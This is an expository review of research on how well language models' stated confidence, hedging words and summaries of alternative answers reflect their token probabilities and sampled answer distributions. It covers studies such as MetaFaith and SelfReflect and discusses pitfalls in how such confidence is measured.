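Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) show how extreme the bunching can be in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*. They had Qwen3-32B label 872 film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence from 0 to 100. It used only eight different numbers, and gave exactly 95 for more than half of the reviews. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stated confidences were similarly concentrated, with an average of 96% falling on its five most common values across four datasets. When the scale was changed to 0–9, Qwen3-32B still bunched its answers, mostly at 8 or 9.

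The printed number hides some variation, because the model also assigns a probability to each digit it could have written. Suppose a model has answered "St. Louis" and is about to write its confidence. It gives the first digit a probability of 0.6 of being 9, 0.3 of being 8 and 0.1 of being 7. After a 9, it gives 5 a probability of 0.7 and 0 a probability of 0.3. Greedy decoding prints 95. Merdjanovska and colleagues propose using the weighted average of the digits instead:

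$$\sum_{d=0}^{9}10d\,P(\text{tens}=d)+\sum_{d=0}^{9}d\,P(\text{units}=d)$$

The weighted average here is 10 × (9 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.3 + 7 × 0.1) + 5 × 0.7 = 88.5. On another question, the model might give 9 a probability of 0.9 and 8 a probability of 0.1 for the first digit, with the same probabilities for the second digit. It would print 95 again, but the weighted average would be 92.5, so the method distinguishes two questions for which the model prints the same number.

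The average is approximate because the probabilities for the second digit apply only after a 9. Computing the exact average would require running the model again for every possible first digit. In the St. Louis example, it would be 87.1 if the model always wrote a 0 after an 8 or a 7. The formula also does not account for an answer of 100.

This distribution over digits is easy to confuse with the distribution over answers. The 0.6 in the example is the probability that the model writes a 9, not the probability that it answers St. Louis. A model could print 95 almost every time, whatever city it names, and still name Chicago in two samples out of ten. It could also name St. Louis every time but rate that answer 70 in some samples and 95 in others. The weighted average removes the randomness of sampling a single number, but it doesn't measure how the answers vary.

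Reaching at least 98% accuracy on the film reviews requires withholding the 39.7% of answers with the lowest printed confidence, but only 28.1% when answers are ranked by the weighted average. The printed numbers allow fewer thresholds, and the next more lenient one falls just short of 98%. Averaged over four datasets, however, the weighted average raised AUROC only from 0.661 to 0.670 and reduced calibration error only from 0.235 to 0.234. If rounding to a few common numbers removed much information about correctness, recovering the digit probabilities should have improved AUROC more. On these tasks, most of the weakness in stated confidence seems to arise before the model chooses its digits.

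Bunching can also distort the evaluation. Merdjanovska and colleagues measured how accuracy improves as a user withholds more of the least confident answers, and summarised each method by the area under the resulting curve. Sampling agreement over four draws takes only a few values, so its curve has only a few points. It ranked first of five methods when they joined those points with straight lines, but last when they used steps, which count only thresholds that exist.

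### What examples and tone change

The examples in a prompt can affect how widely a model's stated confidence scores vary. Base models need worked examples to follow a format, so Zhang and colleagues showed them two questions, each with an answer and a confidence score, and tried every pair of scores on three models and three tasks. When both examples had the same score, the models' own scores bunched together and their correlation with token probabilities fell. When the examples included a very high score, the models' scores rose to between 8 and 10. Scores that were close but different, such as 5 and 6, worked best. The main study used pairs of this kind, so its average correlation of 0.135 comes from prompts chosen partly because they gave high correlations.

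They also tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with irrelevant remarks placed before the task. Some criticised the model's previous answers, some called it a genius, and some were nonsense, including one about discussing philosophy with a toaster. In a separate variant, they instructed the model to make its confidence reflect the probabilities in its final layer.

| Added text | Average stated confidence (0–10) | Correlation with token probability |
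|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Nonsense | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| "Reflect your probabilities" | 8.40 | 0.22 |

The changes were statistically significant for the first three kinds of added text but not for the last row. The habit reading predicts that stated confidence will shift with the tone of the prompt, and praise did raise it most. But criticism also raised it, by about as much as nonsense did, so much of the effect may come from having any extra text before the task, regardless of tone. The rise was small, at most 0.4 points out of 10. The fall in correlation matters more, because irrelevant text removed between a third and a half of an already weak relationship.

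Asking a model to report its internal probabilities had no clear effect. This is unsurprising, since an instruction can't give a model access to information that its stated confidence doesn't already draw on.

### A pre-registered comparison with sampling

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) fixed their hypotheses and pass marks before collecting data, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards. They tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on six levels of task. Three were factual questions about well-known subjects, obscure subjects and deliberately difficult ones. The other three were school arithmetic, easier competition mathematics and harder competition mathematics. Each of the 30 combinations of model and level had 500 questions.

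The researchers compared stated confidence with agreement among ten samples and with the output of a probe they trained on the network's internal activity, but they didn't measure token probabilities. Over all the test questions, the rank correlation between stated confidence and the probe's output was 0.086. (A rank correlation compares only the order of the scores.) They also describe stated confidence as nearly unrelated to sampling agreement, whereas sampling agreement and the probe's output agreed moderately in most of the 30 combinations. Some of that agreement was built in, because they trained the probe to predict whether the samples would disagree.

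When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted each score to match accuracy within each combination, the correlation between stated confidence and the probe rose from 0.086 to 0.83. They attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty. If a model gets 60% of one set of questions right and 10% of another, the adjustment moves an uninformative score to about 60% on the first set and 10% on the second. Two uninformative scores adjusted this way would be strongly correlated across the sets, even though neither distinguishes between questions within a set.

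Stated confidence was not even very consistent across the three formats in which the researchers asked for it: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. They had required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between each pair of formats, but found 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and choices, and −0.07 between numbers and choices. The number was 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 cases. The models were told that a right answer would earn one point and a wrong one would lose two, so answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. Yet models passed in 26.8% of the cases where they had stated 90 or more.

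This instability limits how strongly stated confidence could correlate with anything else. In classical test theory, if two equivalent versions of a measurement correlate at *ρ*, neither can correlate with another quantity at more than about √*ρ*. The correlation of 0.13 between numbers and labels would put that limit at roughly 0.35. This is only a rough guide because the formats aren't strictly equivalent, but it suggests that asking a small model for its confidence once gives a very noisy measurement.

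Ghosh and colleagues also show how a nearly uninformative score can look well calibrated. They split the Brier penalty into three parts:

$$\text{Brier}=\text{reliability}-\text{resolution}+\text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is a squared calibration gap, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far accuracy differs between answers with different scores, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy. On the 842 questions where all the scores were available, adjusted stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.070 for sampling agreement. But sampling agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a lower Brier penalty (0.147 against 0.171).

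The 842 questions came from only 10 of the 30 combinations, and all five models belong to one older and fairly small family. The researchers could not compare the base model with its instruction-tuned counterpart because the base model almost always used just two of the five labels. The grid is good evidence that stated confidence can be nearly unrelated to sampling agreement, but much weaker evidence that current large models behave the same way.

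### Why earlier comparisons disagreed

Researchers have also compared how well stated confidence and token probabilities predict whether an answer is right. Kim and Kang describe three early results. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. In 2024, Ni and colleagues found that token probability worked better for less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues found that agreement among samples worked better than stated confidence.

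These studies made different comparisons. Tian and colleagues could not see token probabilities in the models they tested, so they used the frequency of an answer in ten samples. Xiong and colleagues also used samples. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, used token probabilities, but asked the model only to add "certain" or "uncertain" to its answer. To compare the two, they chose the token-probability threshold that best separated right from wrong answers on a fifth of the questions, then applied it to the rest.

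The threshold gave token probability an advantage. Llama 2 answered 30% of the questions correctly. Its stated certainty matched the correctness of its answers 45% of the time, and the token threshold matched it 73% of the time. But calling every answer uncertain would have scored 70%, because 70% of the answers were wrong. For ChatGPT, stated certainty scored 53%, the threshold scored 67%, and calling every answer uncertain would have scored 58%, so the token probabilities contributed more there. In both cases, much of the apparent gap between stated certainty and token probability comes from the models saying "certain" too often, which a single adjustment could correct.

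Ni and colleagues also show how much averaging can raise a correlation. On individual questions, the rank correlation between the models' words and their token probabilities was between 0.13 and 0.38. When they sorted the questions into ten groups by token probability and compared the group averages, it was as high as 0.95. For ChatGPT on one dataset, it rose from 0.22 by question to 0.95 by group. On average, a model may say "certain" less often as token probability falls, but its words can still be a poor guide to any particular answer.

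Kim and Kang then showed that the result of this comparison can change even if the answers stay the same. They asked five open models, on four sets of questions, for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. They kept each guess and its stated probability fixed, and changed only the text before the guess when computing its token score. In the Olympics example, this would mean computing the probability of "St. Louis" after the bare question, and again after the full prompt that produced it.

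| Score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.702 | 0.433 |
| Token score after the bare question | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token score after the full prompt | 0.757 | 0.308 |

The stated probability was better than the token score at telling right answers from wrong ones after the bare question, but worse after the full prompt. The token score's AUROC rose with the full prompt in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. In 8 of them, which measure did better also changed, by more than sampling error could explain.

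The token score's two calibration errors look identical but have opposite causes. After the bare question, the score averaged 0.149 and was mostly below the models' accuracy. After the full prompt, it averaged 0.732 and was above their accuracy in every combination. Which prompt gave the better-calibrated score therefore depended on how hard the questions were. The full prompt usually did when accuracy was above 50%, but never when accuracy was below 50%.

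Most of the change came from telling the model to give only a short guess. Adding that instruction to the question raised the token score's AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722 when the reply began with "Answer:". The request for a probability hardly affected the ranking. The instruction probably helps because chat models tend to answer a bare question in a full sentence, so the form of a two-word answer lowers its probability. The instruction makes longer wordings much less likely, so the score depends more on the content of the answer.

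Published studies differ on whether they take the token-probability score from a prompt that also asks for confidence. Kim and Kang reviewed 12 comparisons, which used 15 scoring methods. The papers stated the full context for 11 of these methods. Six took the score from a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, and five from one that did. Ni and colleagues' prompt asked for confidence and for an answer of one or few words, which is the kind of context that favours token probability in Kim and Kang's experiments.

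This does not prove that the choice of context caused the earlier disagreement. The studies also used different models, questions, forms of stated confidence and measures of success, and Tian and colleagues had no token score for which to choose a context. Even within one experiment, which method does better can depend on the measure. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that, for Qwen3-32B, stated confidence had a higher AUROC than the token probability of the label (0.661 against 0.623), but token probability did slightly better on their withholding curve. A claim that one of the two is "better calibrated" means little without the prompt, the grading rule and the measure.

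### Token probability is an imperfect reference

Token probability is the standard in all the correlations with it, but it can be badly wrong. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the instruction-tuned models' token probabilities had a calibration error of about 0.29, nearly the same as the error of their stated numbers. In base models, the error was lower for token probabilities, at about 0.13 to 0.14, than for stated numbers, at 0.19. So if an instruction-tuned model's stated confidence matched its token probabilities perfectly, it would reflect them more faithfully but still be no more trustworthy as a guide to whether the answers were correct.

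*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) describes a case in which stated confidence and token probability both failed. Ferdous asked a two-billion-parameter model to identify food in 100 photographs, then degraded the photographs in various ways. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. Under heavy glare, token probability detected errors better than stated confidence did (AUROC 0.91 against 0.69), though there were only 13 errors. When he darkened the images severely, accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, but average stated confidence was still 0.87 and token probability had fallen by only 0.06. Neither was much use for finding the errors. A correlation between the two would not have revealed the problem, because both were too high.

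Asking a model for its confidence can also change the token probabilities that the stated number is compared with. When Zhang and colleagues removed the request from the base models' prompts, accuracy did not change, but the average probability of the chosen option rose from 0.57 to 0.62 with one prompt and from 0.60 to 0.62 with the other. The instruction-tuned models showed no significant change.

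### A weak correlation does not make the number empty

The stated number depends on the answer. In a separate experiment, Kim and Kang inserted chosen answers into the model's reply and let the model write only the probability. It gave answers taken from unrelated questions an average of 0.18 and the reference answers 0.82. Always writing 0.9 after a short answer could not produce that difference. The model was poor at finer distinctions, though. On the same questions, it gave a correct answer only 0.056 more than a plausible wrong answer from another model.

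Two other results from this experiment suggest that a model's stated confidence is connected to its own tendency to give an answer. When a trivia question had several accepted spellings, the models gave the reference spelling, which was usually the one they wrote themselves, 0.114 more confidence than the first listed alternative. On questions that a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, without being told whose it was. Neither difference would be expected if confidence depended only on the facts. Both could arise if the stated number partly reflected how readily the model would produce the answer, or if it simply rose with familiar names.

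Stated confidence can also be useful without being calibrated. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial model. A simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time. When they weighted each vote by the model's stated confidence from 0 to 10, accuracy rose to 78.3%. The simple vote used a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, so the gain may partly reflect different answers rather than better weighting. The experiment also covered only one model.

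A correlation as low as 0.135 is also compatible with both scores being quite informative. Suppose stated confidence and token probability each correlate at 0.4 with whether the answer is right, and have nothing else in common. Their correlation with each other would then be 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and combining them would predict correctness better than either one alone. Under the evaluation reading, we would expect roughly this correlation if a model assesses its answer using information that played no part in choosing it. But a model that habitually lowers its number when a question looks difficult could produce the same correlation. The low correlation is therefore evidence against a direct report of token probability, but it doesn't show whether the model is evaluating its answer or following such a habit.

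## Certainty and hedging in ordinary prose

Most answers from language models don't include a numerical confidence level. A model might write that the 1904 Olympics "were held in St. Louis" or "were probably held in St. Louis", and the reader has to judge the model's confidence from the wording. To test whether the wording matches the model's answer distribution, researchers need to measure both how certain the sentence sounds and how consistently the model gives that answer.

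### Scoring the tone of a sentence

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed the measure that much of the later work has adopted. They define an assertion's decisiveness, or stated confidence, as the probability a reader would give it based only on the response, and they use a second language model as the reader. To estimate intrinsic confidence, they sample 20 more answers to the question and take the share that don't contradict the assertion. The faithfulness score is one minus the gap between the two, so a gap of 0.3 gives a score of 0.7.

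Suppose that 14 of the 20 new answers to the Olympics question name St. Louis and six name Chicago or London. The model's confidence in St. Louis is then 1 − 6/20 = 0.7. With invented but plausible decisiveness scores, three wordings of the answer would come out like this:

| Response | Decisiveness | Faithfulness if 14 of 20 agree | Faithfulness if all 20 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Games were in St. Louis." | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
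| "It was probably St. Louis." | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| "Possibly St. Louis, but I'm not sure." | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The flat answer is the most faithful of the three when all the samples agree, so a flat style alone doesn't show that an answer leaves out uncertainty. It also doesn't show that the answer is right, since the same wrong answer in every sample would also score 1. In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix.

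If tone follows the distribution, the wording should become less certain when the samples start to disagree. To test this, the 2024 paper sorts answers into ten groups by confidence and gives each group equal weight. A model that always sounds certain therefore scores about 0.5, even if most of its answers are highly consistent.

### Default prose is flat

Yona, Aharoni and Geva tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models on real search queries and on PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure people and places. When asked for a brief, one-sentence answer, none of the models hedged, and the scores ran from 0.52 to 0.57. The request for brevity may have discouraged hedging, but the models' tone carried no information about their answer distributions.

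*MetaFaith* extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets, with 1,000 questions from each dataset. Without instructions about uncertainty, average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and models often sounded almost fully certain even when their other answers disagreed. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini both scored 0.00 on a hallucination-detection dataset. A zero is possible only if confidence sits at one extreme and tone at the other, so it reflects how the answers cluster as well as how the model writes. If confidence had covered the whole range from 0 to 1, even the worst possible tone for every answer would have scored 0.25. The comparison answers came from beam search, which looks for the most probable strings instead of sampling at random, so they are only a rough guide to the answer distribution.

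Most flat answers can be faithful despite these low scores. If a model always sounds certain, the faithfulness of each answer equals the model's confidence in it, so the plain average over all answers is the model's average confidence. On PopQA, the highest average confidence in the 2024 study was about 0.8, so that model's flat answers were about 0.8 faithful on average, although the equal weighting brought its score close to 0.5. The plain average describes the answers a user would typically see, while the weighted score measures whether the tone changes when it should.

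### Prompts soften the tone, which raises the score by itself

Asking for hedges helps somewhat. In the 2024 study, an instruction to convey uncertainty raised Gemini Ultra's score to 0.70 on PopQA, and adding examples raised GPT-4's to 0.63. The correlation between tone and confidence was still weak, because the models hedged some answers that they gave consistently and stated some inconsistent answers without hedging. *MetaFaith* tried four simple requests and found that the wording mattered little. Even when the best prompt for each dataset was chosen after the results were known, average scores were between 0.50 and 0.62.

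The prompts that give *MetaFaith* its name go further. They tell the model that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty and supply examples of hedged language. Average scores rose by up to 0.30 over no instruction and up to 0.24 over a simple request to hedge. A follow-up on PopQA removed the description of self-awareness and kept the rest. The ranges cover prompts written by two different models:

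| Model | Simple request | Hedging examples only | Examples and self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

Between half and about three quarters of each gain came without any mention of self-awareness. That matters because a model can raise this score just by sounding less sure of everything. Suppose it uses the same decisiveness *d* for every answer, whatever its confidence *v*. If the confidences cover the whole range evenly, its score is

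$$1-\int_0^1 |d-v|\,dv=\frac{1}{2}+d(1-d)$$

Constant certainty (*d* = 1) scores 0.5, a constant "probably" (*d* = 0.7) scores 0.71, and a constant "maybe" (*d* = 0.5) scores 0.75. The 2024 paper also gives 0.5 as the score for a random level of decisiveness, but this holds only if the model picks at random between full certainty and none. Levels drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 would score 0.67.

No score in the table is above 0.75, so a model that ignored its answer distribution could in principle have matched all of them. This doesn't show that the models ignored theirs, but it makes the correlation between tone and confidence better evidence than the score. In *MetaFaith* that correlation was weak. Across datasets, average decisiveness had a statistically significant correlation with average confidence for only two of the 16 models, and the stronger correlation (0.65) was for the base version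 of Llama 3.1 8B.

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* revised the score to make it less sensitive to how a model's confidence is distributed. With the *MetaFaith* prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and GPT-5 0.61. On PopQA alone, GPT-5 scored 0.50. The revised scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, but the problem evidently persists in newer, more capable models, even with help from the prompt.

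The two papers disagree about how much accuracy is lost. *MetaFaith* reports that its prompts largely preserve accuracy. In the 2026 experiments, accuracy fell from 0.31 to 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.55 to 0.51 for Qwen3-8B.

### Does "probably" have a stable meaning?

All these scores are based on how a person would read a hedge, but a model might use hedges consistently with different meanings. If its answers containing "perhaps" were right nine times in ten, a user could learn to read "perhaps" as 90%.

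Liu, Zong and colleagues tested this in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (ACL 2025). They gave five open models and two versions of GPT-4o questions from seven datasets, including grade-school mathematics, medicine and law. For each model and dataset, they collected the answers that contained a given phrase and calculated the percentage that were right. GPT-4o wrote "fairly certain" in 31 answers on one dataset and was right in 20 of them, so the phrase's value was 64.5%. They then checked how well these values predicted accuracy on new questions.

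When the models expressed confidence in phrases, the average calibration error was 8.2 percentage points on new questions from the same dataset and 17.7 on questions from other datasets. When they stated a number instead, the error was 16.6. That comparison favours the phrases because the researchers used known answers to set each phrase's value, which removes any general overconfidence, but did not adjust the models' numbers.

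The good result on similar data is weaker evidence than it looks. Like the scores that Ghosh and colleagues adjusted to match accuracy, a phrase's value can predict accuracy within a dataset even if the model adds the phrase to every answer, which gives the user no information. The real models showed signs of this, since the values of their phrases rose and fell with their overall accuracy on each dataset (average correlation of 0.76).

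The order of the phrases was also unstable. For phrases that a model used on two datasets, the accuracy rankings had an average correlation of only 0.21. Small samples can distort a ranking, since an accuracy based on 31 answers has a standard error of nearly 9 points, but the average correlation was still 0.21 when the researchers kept only phrases that occurred at least 100 times.

To read "probably" as a percentage, a reader needs a record of how often that particular model is right when it uses "probably" about that kind of question. That record already shows roughly how accurate the model is on those questions, so the word may add little. The setting can also affect whether a model mentions probability at all. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious.

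### Whether a model hedges matters more than how

These values measure accuracy, not faithfulness. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, repeated the design but used sampling agreement instead of accuracy. They tested 13 models on 11 datasets, told each model to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain, and treated the absence of a hedge as a separate phrase.

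The result was much the same. The average gap between a phrase's usual sampling agreement and the agreement on a particular sentence ranged from 0.08 to 0.16 within a dataset and from 0.12 to 0.29 across datasets. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest gaps, 0.08 and 0.12, partly because its phrases all meant nearly the same thing and so transferred easily. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of their values was only 8% of the average.

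At first sight, these models ranked their phrases more consistently than those in the 2025 study, with rank correlations of 0.68 or more for most of them. Much of that consistency disappeared when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences:

| Model | Rank correlation, all sentences | Hedged sentences only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
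| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |

For most models, then, whether an answer contains a hedge is informative about the answer distribution, but the choice between "probably" and "possibly" is much less so. The least faithful answers mostly used wording that the model usually reserved for consistent answers. Liu and Cohan suggest that models may use such confident wording automatically, and that their less confident hedges reflect more genuine doubt. If so, users have more reason to treat "possibly" as a sign of doubt than to treat a flat assertion as a sign of certainty.

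This gives some support to the view that stated confidence reports a probability distribution, but a habit of hedging on hard questions could produce the same result. For several models, the values of the phrases rose and fell with accuracy across datasets, as we would expect from such a habit.

Liu and Cohan also tried the self-awareness prompt on four models. It made the phrases harder to tell apart by sampling agreement. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread of the phrases' values relative to their average fell from 0.29 to 0.13. A prompt that taught models to match each phrase to their own distribution should have widened the spread. The fall is consistent with the prompt mostly making the models hedge more freely.

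### What readers hear

Decisiveness scores are meant to reflect a reader's impression, so their accuracy depends on how closely the model assigning them matches human readers. *MetaFaith* compared several judge models with human ratings. On 300 short answers with added hedges, the chosen judge's scores had a correlation of 0.67 with the ratings people had given those hedges, and on 800 longer texts the correlation was 0.68. The scores therefore account for less than half of the variation in human ratings. The correlation for the 2024 set-up was only 0.21 on the short answers, so some of the weak link between tone and confidence in that study may come from noisy scoring. The finding that models didn't hedge by default is more reliable because it doesn't depend on precise scores.

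A single number may also be the wrong way to represent a phrase. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* gives each expression a Beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1. Two phrases could both average 70% but have standard deviations of 5 and 14 points, and the second would be much vaguer.

There is less evidence on how tone affects trust. The 2024 paper cites a user study by Kim and colleagues which suggests that plain-language hedges can make people rely less on a model's answers. *MetaFaith* also asked people to compare responses, and they preferred those written with its prompts 83% of the time. But the other responses came from a model that had also been asked to hedge, so the study didn't compare hedged prose with unhedged prose. The preference also doesn't show that readers trusted the right answers more. To isolate the effect of tone, an experiment would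 have to change only the wording of an answer and record whether people accept it.

Padding can raise the faithfulness score, so length needs a separate test. Suppose a model answers a question in one unhedged sentence and has a confidence of 0.5 in it. The response scores 0.5. If the model adds four unhedged background statements that it would repeat every time, the average gap falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the score rises to 0.9. The answer is as doubtful as before, and the added sentences give the user no reason to doubt it.

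## Asking a model to describe its whole spread of answers

A hedge or a percentage doesn't tell the reader what other answers the model might give. A model that could report its whole answer distribution should be able to write something like "St. Louis, about 70%, but it could be Chicago or possibly London". This is a harder test than asking for one percentage, because a habit of writing "90%" will often land near the right number but won't help the model name the alternatives in its own samples.

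### How SelfReflect scores a description

Researchers at Apple built a benchmark for such descriptions. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026), in *SelfReflect*, the current version of their *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, begin by defining an ideal summary. Suppose one person has read 50 sampled answers to the Olympics question and another has read only a one-sentence summary. Both have to predict what the model will write next time. The summary is ideal if the second person can predict as well as the first:

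$$I(A_{1:N};B)=I(S;B)$$

*A* stands for the *N* samples, *S* for the summary and *B* for the next answer. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

By this definition alone, a summary in a private code would qualify, because it can contain the information without being readable. Kirchhof and colleagues therefore use a second language model, Qwen2.5 7B, as a judge that reads the summary. They sample a new answer, hide one word and ask the judge to fill it in twice, once after reading the 50 samples and once after reading only the summary. If the summary is good, the judge's two sets of word probabilities should match.

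Suppose the new answer is "The Games were held in ___". The predictions below are invented. Each distance is the amount of probability that must move to turn that prediction into the one in the first row.

| What the judge has read | St. Louis | Chicago | London | Paris | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The samples | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | – |
| "St. Louis." | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.26 |
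| "Probably St. Louis, possibly Chicago." | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.08 |
| "Probably St. Louis, possibly Paris." | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

A summary that hedges with the wrong alternative does no better than an unhedged answer. A score based on how decisive the sentence sounds would be the same for the last two summaries.

The full metric repeats the procedure for 50 new answers per question, hiding each word in turn except for common ones such as "the", and averages over 1,000 questions from each dataset. The judge's raw predictions often put nearly all the probability on one word, so Kirchhof and colleagues flatten them with a temperature of 5, which helps the metric detect small differences between summaries. The final scores have no natural scale and can be interpreted only by comparison with a baseline.

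They also checked that the metric can tell summaries apart. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote good summaries of sampled answers and "almost-good" ones that were accurate but left out some possibilities or details. SelfReflect rated the good summary better in 93% of pairs, whereas a language model asked to rate the summaries did so in 47%. SelfReflect also rated summaries with percentages better than summaries that joined the same options with "or" in 80% of pairs. Its ratings agreed with the majority of human raters almost as well as individual raters agreed with each other (0.69 against 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement). It is less dependable on a single question. In a multiple-choice test where the exact distance was known, the rank correlation between SelfReflect's score and that distance was 0.65 per question.

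### A prompted summary is worse than a plain answer

Kirchhof and colleagues tested 16 instruction-tuned models on three sets of factual questions. Each model gave only its most probable answer, a summary of all the answers it considered possible, and a similar summary after reasoning step by step. It also summarised 20 of its own sampled answers, which the researchers had pasted into the prompt. The scores below are in thousandths, and lower is better.

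| Model | Questions where all samples agreed | Plain answer | Prompted summary | Step-by-step summary | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 7% | 96 | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 50% | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

Qwen2.5 72B's plain answer described its answer distribution better (91, where lower is better) than its attempt to summarise the distribution (94), and reasoning made the summary worse still (96). When all the samples agree, the plain answer is already the best possible summary, and any alternative the model adds can only make it worse. Only three of the 16 models wrote step-by-step summaries that beat their plain answers, none by more than two points, and these were the models whose samples agreed least often. So part of the poor result comes from models listing alternatives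 on questions where they had none, as they would if they habitually listed alternatives on request.

Four reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces, did no better. QwQ 32B and a distilled DeepSeek R1 both scored 96 for plain answers, but 105 and 108 for summaries. Two Qwen3 models scored only one and three points higher for summaries than for plain answers.

Qwen2.5 72B scored 84 with 20 samples in the prompt (last column of the table), so it understood the task and could write a good summary. On a separate set of questions, people who read and summarised the samples scored 90, and the model scored 88. When the model worked alone, it lacked the information in the samples. Either the network contained no summary of the answers the model hadn't written, or it couldn't use that summary in the text it produced.

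Fine-tuning didn't supply the information either. Kirchhof and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 10,000 summaries of real samples. Its scores improved on the training questions but not on new ones, even from the same dataset, which suggests that it memorised summaries instead of learning to read its own distribution.

### Hidden alternatives and invented ones

To see what goes wrong, Kirchhof and colleagues sorted the questions by whether Qwen2.5 72B's samples contained one answer or several, and by whether its step-by-step summary included one or several.

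| | Summary names one answer | Summary names several |
|---|---|---|
| Samples contain one answer | 18% | 36% |
| Samples contain several | 7% | 39% |

The samples contained several answers on 46% of the questions, and a plain answer omits the alternatives in all of these cases. The step-by-step summaries omitted them on only 7%, but on 36% of questions they included alternatives that appeared in none of the samples.

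The summaries are weakly related to the distribution, though Kirchhof and colleagues describe them as nearly independent of it. The summary named several answers on 85% of the questions where the samples disagreed and on 67% of those where they agreed, a correlation of 0.21. A summary that names one answer raises the chance that the samples agree from 54% to 72%, but the model wrote such a summary only a quarter of the time.

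The table is also a rough measure that could be off in either direction. "St. Louis, 98%, or conceivably Chicago" would count as naming several answers, and 50 samples would miss an answer with a probability of 1% about three times in five. Some of the summaries in the 36% may therefore have been right to mention a rare answer. But the 39% includes summaries that named several answers and got the alternatives wrong.

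With their extra alternatives, the step-by-step summaries included the correct answer slightly more often than the plain answers did. A language model that checked them against the reference answers found the correct answer in 71.3% of the plain answers, 74.1% of the step-by-step summaries and 76.0% of the summaries of real samples. Across the models tested, the step-by-step summaries were about three times as long as the plain answers, and naming more candidates makes it easier to include the right one. Yet the step-by-step summaries were worse descriptions of the model's samples than the plain answers were. The evaluation reading would lead us to expect this combination, though a model could also produce plausible alternatives from general knowledge of the subject without evaluating anything.

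### Longer reasoning improves the number

Another way to give a model information about its alternatives is to let it write them down. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, asked a distilled 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 to answer 270 questions, mostly factual recall and mathematics, and to state its confidence in each answer. They controlled the length of its reasoning by cutting it off at a fixed budget and, if it stopped early, adding the word "Wait" to make it continue. They compared its stated confidence with the semantic entropy of ten short answers it gave without reasoning.

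| | Accuracy, facts | AUROC, facts | Accuracy, maths | AUROC, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | 51% | 0.66 | 27% | 0.59 |
| Stated confidence, 200 tokens of reasoning | 53% | 0.84 | 56% | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy, ten answers | 47% | 0.89 | 25% | 0.86 |

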